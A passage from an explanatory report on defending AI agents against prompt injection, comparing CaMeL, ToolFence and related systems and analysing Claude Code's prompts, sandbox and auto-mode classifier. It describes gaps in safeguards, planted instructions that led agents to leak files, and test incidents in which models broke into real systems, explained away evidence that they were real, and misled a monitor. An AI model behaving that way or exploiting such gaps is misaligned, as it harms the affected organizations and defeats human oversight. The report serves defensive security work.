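| Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.1% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 32.1% | 26.4% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agents solved only 61% to 65% as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. Tallam and Miller cite an early figure of 67% of tasks solved, while *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which CaMeL solved 29 of 97 tasks, again with no successful attacks. The share of tasks solved evidently depends a good deal on the model and on how testers set up CaMeL.

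The 0% attack success rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because AgentDojo has become easy to pass. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got 0% with GPT-4o by having a model remove suspicious text from tool results, and the agent still solved 74.1% of tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran tests with AgentDojo's tools divided among several agents, and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defense. They warn that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large red-teaming exercise.

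AgentDojo also has few cases of the problem that CaMeL's labels address. Li and colleagues classified 524 of its 629 cases as attacks that need a tool the user's task doesn't, and only 85 as attacks that just change an argument. (The other 20 fit neither group.) The best argument for CaMeL is therefore its design, as with the proxy that hides forbidden tools. No wording can add a tool call to CaMeL's program, whereas a model that removes suspicious text might miss a cleverly written attack.

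### Why tasks fail, and what CaMeL costs

The planning model has to write its program before any data arrives, so it needs a description of the format of each tool's results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well. Some tasks don't suit an advance plan. If Ana asks her assistant to do everything on the to-do list in Bob's e-mail, the planning model can't choose the tools in advance because they depend on what is on the list.

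CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a test of several agents working together on professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any rules about data, and real rules would probably block some more tasks.

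In the original CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues report that the median task took 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent. Delay may be a bigger problem. When Li and colleagues ran 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, each case averaged 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without it, partly because the planning model had to rewrite programs that failed. Li and colleagues used the same large model for planning and reading. Willison notes that a smaller model could do the reading, perhaps on the user's own computer, and the company that runs the planning model would then never receive the user's e-mails.

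Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to systems like CaMeL. It counts the tasks a protected agent finishes without asking anyone, and compares them with what an undefended agent does when free to take any action. Many real agents aren't that free. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, asks the user before any tool call that does more than read. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the tasks an agent solves with at most k approvals each:

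TCR@k = (tasks solved with at most k approvals) / (all tasks).

Suppose an agent solves five of ten tasks without approval, two more with one approval each and one more with three. Its TCR@0 is 50%, its TCR@1 is 70% and its TCR@3 is 80%. Labels save the user work compared with approving every consequential action, because the agent needs to ask only when a call breaks a rule. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks solved.

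### Asking less often

Kolluri and colleagues reduced the questions further with Prudentia, an agent they built on FIDES. FIDES is a Microsoft system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Its planning model can choose to read untrusted data, which makes tasks like Bob's to-do list possible, but doing so tightens the limits on what the model can do afterward.

Prudentia's planning model also receives the rules, so it can avoid steps that would need approval. It can ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If Bob's e-mail lists ten things to do, Ana can vouch for it once instead of approving ten calls. At best, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES on AgentDojo. But vouching for an e-mail means trusting all of it, including any instruction Ana didn't notice, so this option suits short messages better than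 long documents.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. Suppose a security team's agent has to analyze an alert and then disconnect a computer from the network, and disconnecting it requires another team's approval. If the program has no approval step, CaMeL detects the problem only after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT follows every path through the program, finds one where the approval is missing, and has the planning model correct the program. It can also enforce rules about the whole task, such as closing every ticket the agent opens. To keep the check manageable, it treats loops as if they could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

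### Several agents, or a screen

CaMeL's protection of a single agent doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. When one agent delegates work to another, it may include text from a file in its instructions. The second agent treats those instructions as a trusted request from its user, so the text loses its untrusted label. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data separately, with the labels attached to the data. In their version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the fix.

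Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for what the screen might show, such as a cookie notice. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

An attacker can't add actions to these programs, but a fake button in an advertisement can still make the agent take the wrong branch. Rules about arguments do little to prevent this, since a click at the same point on the screen might close a window or delete a file.

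### Fixing each argument with ToolFence

ToolFence keeps CaMeL's idea of checking where arguments came from but drops the advance program. The agent works in the usual way, reading tool results and choosing its next step. Before it starts, a separate model that receives only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions writes a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, limits how often the agent may use it and assigns every argument to one of three types:

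- Fixed: the value must be the one in the user's request.
- Derived: the value must appear in the results of a named source.
- Free: the agent may choose the value, because it doesn't affect who gets money, data or access.

Take the tool send_money(recipient, amount) and the request "Pay $100 to the account in december-bill.txt". The amount is fixed at 100, the recipient is derived from the bill, and the agent may pay once. Neither argument is free, though a payment reference might be. If the bill names a company called BillPay, a program without a language model decides as follows:

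| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| send_money(BillPay, 100), before reading the bill | Block | The source has no results yet |
| send_money(BillPay, 100), after reading the bill | Allow | Both arguments match |
| send_money(Mallory, 100) | Block | Mallory is not in the bill |
| send_money(BillPay, 900) | Block | The amount is fixed at 100 |
| send_money(BillPay, 100), a second time | Block | The agent has already paid once |

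A forged bill would still pass, because the user told the agent to trust the bill. Data can also reach the wrong place through an unrestricted argument, so the model that writes the permissions has to identify which arguments matter.

If the agent needs a tool that isn't on the list, another model reviews the request and can add a permission. This makes ToolFence more flexible than CaMeL, but part of its security depends on a model's judgment.

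Li and colleagues compared the two systems on four benchmarks. These are the attack success rates with Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | No defense | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Files, messages and web pages | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ASB | Tool results and the agent's stored memory | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
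| AgentLAB | Many records, over a long task | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

ToolFence solved 64.3% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, two percentage points less than the undefended agent and 21 more than CaMeL. It took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. ToolFence's developers ran these tests, but the differences in task success and speed are large. CaMeL's guarantee assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so its failures on MCPTox don't contradict the guarantee.

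The argument checks provide most of the protection against attacks. On ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, removing them raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewing model instead left attack success almost unchanged, at 4.8%, but reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

In a further test, ToolFence allowed 5 of 285 unauthorized calls. All five came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. Because the number came from the user, a check on sources would not block it. The AgentLAB attacks instead spread instructions over several records until a harmful step seemed necessary for the task. Li and colleagues found that the reviewing model could then grant overly broad permissions.

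## Limiting a coding agent with sandboxes and action checks

CaMeL and ToolFence check calls to a known set of tools, but a coding agent can run almost any command a programmer could type. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a project's files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), often on the developer's computer. Anthropic limits it in three ways. Claude Code can ask the user before an action, a sandbox can restrict a command's access to files and network addresses, and a classifier can approve or block actions in the user's place.

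### Asking the user first

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but asked for approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this seemed workable because most users were developers who could judge a command. Within weeks, users developed approval fatigue. They saw so many prompts that they stopped paying attention to them.

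Anthropic's earlier figures showed users approving about 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. A careful user would also approve 97% if the agent proposed three bad commands in every hundred, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests a possible reason for the difference. Coding tools give users the most information when they present plans and file edits, while most prompts show only a raw command on one line.

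An experiment provides better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, who may be more careful.

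By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover any Python script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

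### A sandbox for files and network addresses

A sandbox reduces the need for permission prompts by limiting what a command can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced one for Claude Code in October 2025. The operating system enforces the limits while a command runs, so they also apply to any script or program that the command starts.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can by default change files only in the project's folder and a temporary folder. It can read most files on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys, unless the user protects them. It can't connect directly to the internet. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the name of each site the command tries to reach against a list of approved sites, which starts empty.

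The file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's control could read a developer's keys and send them out. Without the file limit, it could alter a startup or settings file and give itself network access the next time that file ran.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. That might also make the remaining prompts more useful, since the testers caught more when they had seen fewer prompts. But Anthropic published no matching figure for how much harm the sandbox prevented.

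The sandbox is off by default and has several gaps:

- It covers shell commands only. Claude's file-editing tools and MCP servers run outside it.
- If it can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting.
- If a command fails inside it, Claude may try the command again outside. The user or the classifier normally has to approve this, but a rule that already allows the command also allows the second attempt.

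### A classifier in the user's place

In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most of the prompts. Since August it has become the default for interactive sessions. Anthropic's documentation gives the order in which Claude Code checks an action, which is roughly this:

1. If one of the user's own rules covers the action, the rule decides. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python script.
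2. Claude Code allows most reading and most edits inside the project's folder.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job.

The classifier is a language model. It receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of Claude's tool calls, but not the tools' results or Claude's explanations. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, withholding the results keeps text on a malicious web page from influencing the classifier, and withholding the explanations keeps Claude from arguing it into a bad decision. The drawback is that the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up or made up the number of a job it wants to cancel.

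The classifier works in two stages, much like Anthropic's cascade for weapons questions. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. A second stage reasons about the flagged actions and releases the ones it considers harmless. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | What counts as an error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | Blocking a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
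| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missing a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missing a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but raises the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. That estimate is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not approved a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history.

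Anthropic has since reported better results. The August version blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands in the testers' study. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's project. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is due more to the models than to auto mode.

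Outside researchers found that checking models missed fewer unauthorized actions when simply told what the user had authorized. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) added a statement of this authorization to the requests that three products send to their checking models. The share of unauthorized actions missed fell from 92% to between 20% and 26% for OpenAI's Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code missed 8% with the statement, but the paper gives its miss rate without the statement as 10 of 24 (42%) in one place and 67% in another, so the size of the improvement is unclear. False alarms fell for all three products.

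A stronger checking model could not replace the statement. When the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 for Claude Code's second stage, misses fell to 1 of 24, but only because the model refused all 197 requests it received. Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict, so it blocked 134 of the 224 authorized actions, up from 23.

### A miss rate over hundreds of steps

A 17% miss rate doesn't mean that 17 of every 100 steps go wrong, because most steps are harmless. If a share d of steps is dangerous and the check misses a share m of those, the formula used for flags in a Fable 5 session gives the chance of at least one miss in n steps:

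1 − (1 − d × m)ⁿ.

Suppose one step in 1,000 is dangerous, and each is independent of the others:

| Check | Dangerous actions missed | Chance that at least one gets through in 500 steps | Chance in 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 39% | 99% |
| A person as inattentive as the testers | 86.4% | 35% | 99% |
| The classifier, as measured in March | 17% | 8% | 57% |

The two miss rates come from different sets of commands, but the gap between them is large. For one long session, the classifier is much better than no check. Over ten such sessions, the chance that a dangerous action gets through is still 57%. This depends heavily on how often the agent attempts something dangerous, which Anthropic hasn't published. If it did so at one step in 10,000, the chance would be 8%.

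Dangerous steps also tend to come in groups, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may try again after a block. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of being missed, there would be a 43% chance that at least one got through (1 − 0.83³). The real figure is probably lower, because similar attempts will often get the same verdict. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may be in the habit of approving everything. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, and the agent keeps working without the blocked action.

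At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions will have about two of them blocked. Usually Claude just has to find another way, but false alarms would be a serious nuisance if each block ended the session.

### Deleting a branch on the server

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code, "Clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work on a project, and it can exist on the developer's computer, on a shared server such as GitHub, or both. The developer means the ones on the computer. Claude finds an old-looking branch on GitHub, which a colleague still needs, and proposes this command:

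`git push origin --delete old-login`

Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes a similar case.

If Claude Code asks first, the developer sees the command and can refuse it. But it looks much like a command to delete the developer's own copy, and the developer may already have approved several of those. If Claude has written a script that deletes every branch matching a pattern, the approval prompt might not name old-login.

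The sandbox's file limits don't help, because the branch is on GitHub's server. The network limit blocks the command only if the developer hasn't approved GitHub. Most developers who use GitHub would approve it early on, since they need it to share their work. The proxy normally checks only the site's name, which is the same for a harmless upload and a deletion. The web version of Claude Code has a stricter proxy that checks which branch such a command would change, and it should stop this one.

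In auto mode, the classifier receives the developer's request along with the command. The request was vague and didn't name old-login, and the deletion can't easily be undone, so the classifier should block the deletion. Claude can then delete only the local branches or ask what the developer meant. A reply such as "you can delete branches" wouldn't lift the block, because the developer has to name the branch. However, this is the kind of case the classifier gets wrong, since it may treat "clean up" as consent to the deletion.

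The sandbox can also interfere with the classifier. A developer can set the sandbox to approve every command that stays within its limits. If GitHub is on the approved list, those commands include the deletion, which in some sessions would run without reaching the classifier. The developer can prevent this by adding a rule that makes Claude Code ask before any "git push" command, even inside the sandbox, but it would then also ask before every ordinary upload.

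### The open connection in Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic relied on a network limit that was not in place during some of its cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed three incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems. The models were supposed to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

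The limit failed because nobody had checked it. Anthropic had also turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do, and no one was monitoring the runs live. Anthropic found the three incidents by searching 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

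At first Anthropic blamed mainly the setup. In September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and taking harmful actions to finish the task. A correct network limit would have prevented the harm whether or not the models treated the systems as real.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar cases at other companies. OpenAI's models, by contrast, escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Checking the settings would not have prevented that, so developers also need to test a sandbox against attempts to break out.

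Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, and it lists the remedies:

- Test environments have no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the test, the model tries to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, so that testers can fix any weakness.
- Testers confirm that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere.
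- The instructions state what is off limits as an order ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), which may turn out to be false.
- A monitor runs throughout. In Anthropic's own tests, a new classifier blocks attempts to escape or use an unexpected internet connection, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also replayed the three July incidents to find out what its existing checks would have done. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of the model's actions in one incident and 55% in another, which Anthropic thinks would have been enough to stop both incidents. In the third, it would have blocked only 7%, possibly because it is instructed to allow this kind of security exercise. The new escape classifier caught all three reliably, but Anthropic built it in response to these incidents, so they are an easy test for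 it.

Another monitor, which reviews records afterward, flagged about 1% of the actions in the most serious incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. This supports the decision to withhold Claude's explanations from the auto mode classifier.

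### Choosing between a classifier and a fixed limit

A fixed limit protects better than an action check when the user's own instructions are harmful. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup. One step was to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. A check that compares actions with the user's wishes is unlikely to block this, because the request came from the user. A sandbox that denies access to the file or the address still stops the leak.

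But a fixed limit can work as configured and still let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had to connect to Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its approved list. Outside researchers planted a file containing hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network limit allowed the upload because it checked the site but not whose account received the files. An access rule that checks the tool but not its arguments has a similar gap. Anthropic fixed the problem by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

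Many rules also can't be written as fixed limits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) studied the security rules that developers write in the instruction files Claude Code reads. The product's built-in controls could enforce an estimated 16.6% of them, based on an automated classifier, and comparison with human labels suggested that this estimate was too high. For example, a pattern that matches commands can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it can't check what a file contains. A language model can try to apply such a rule, though it will sometimes be wrong.

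It makes sense to use fixed limits for the few outcomes that must never happen, such as a command reading a password file, and the classifier for rules that depend on meaning. Anthropic still recommends that a person review changes to important live systems. A developer who relies on the sandbox should set Claude Code to exit if the sandbox can't start, and turn off retries outside it.

The developer should also test that the limits work. Anthropic's documentation suggests having Claude try to create a file in the user's home folder, which the sandbox should normally prevent. A similar test on the security-test machines, such as a single request to a public website, would have revealed the open connection before any model started work.
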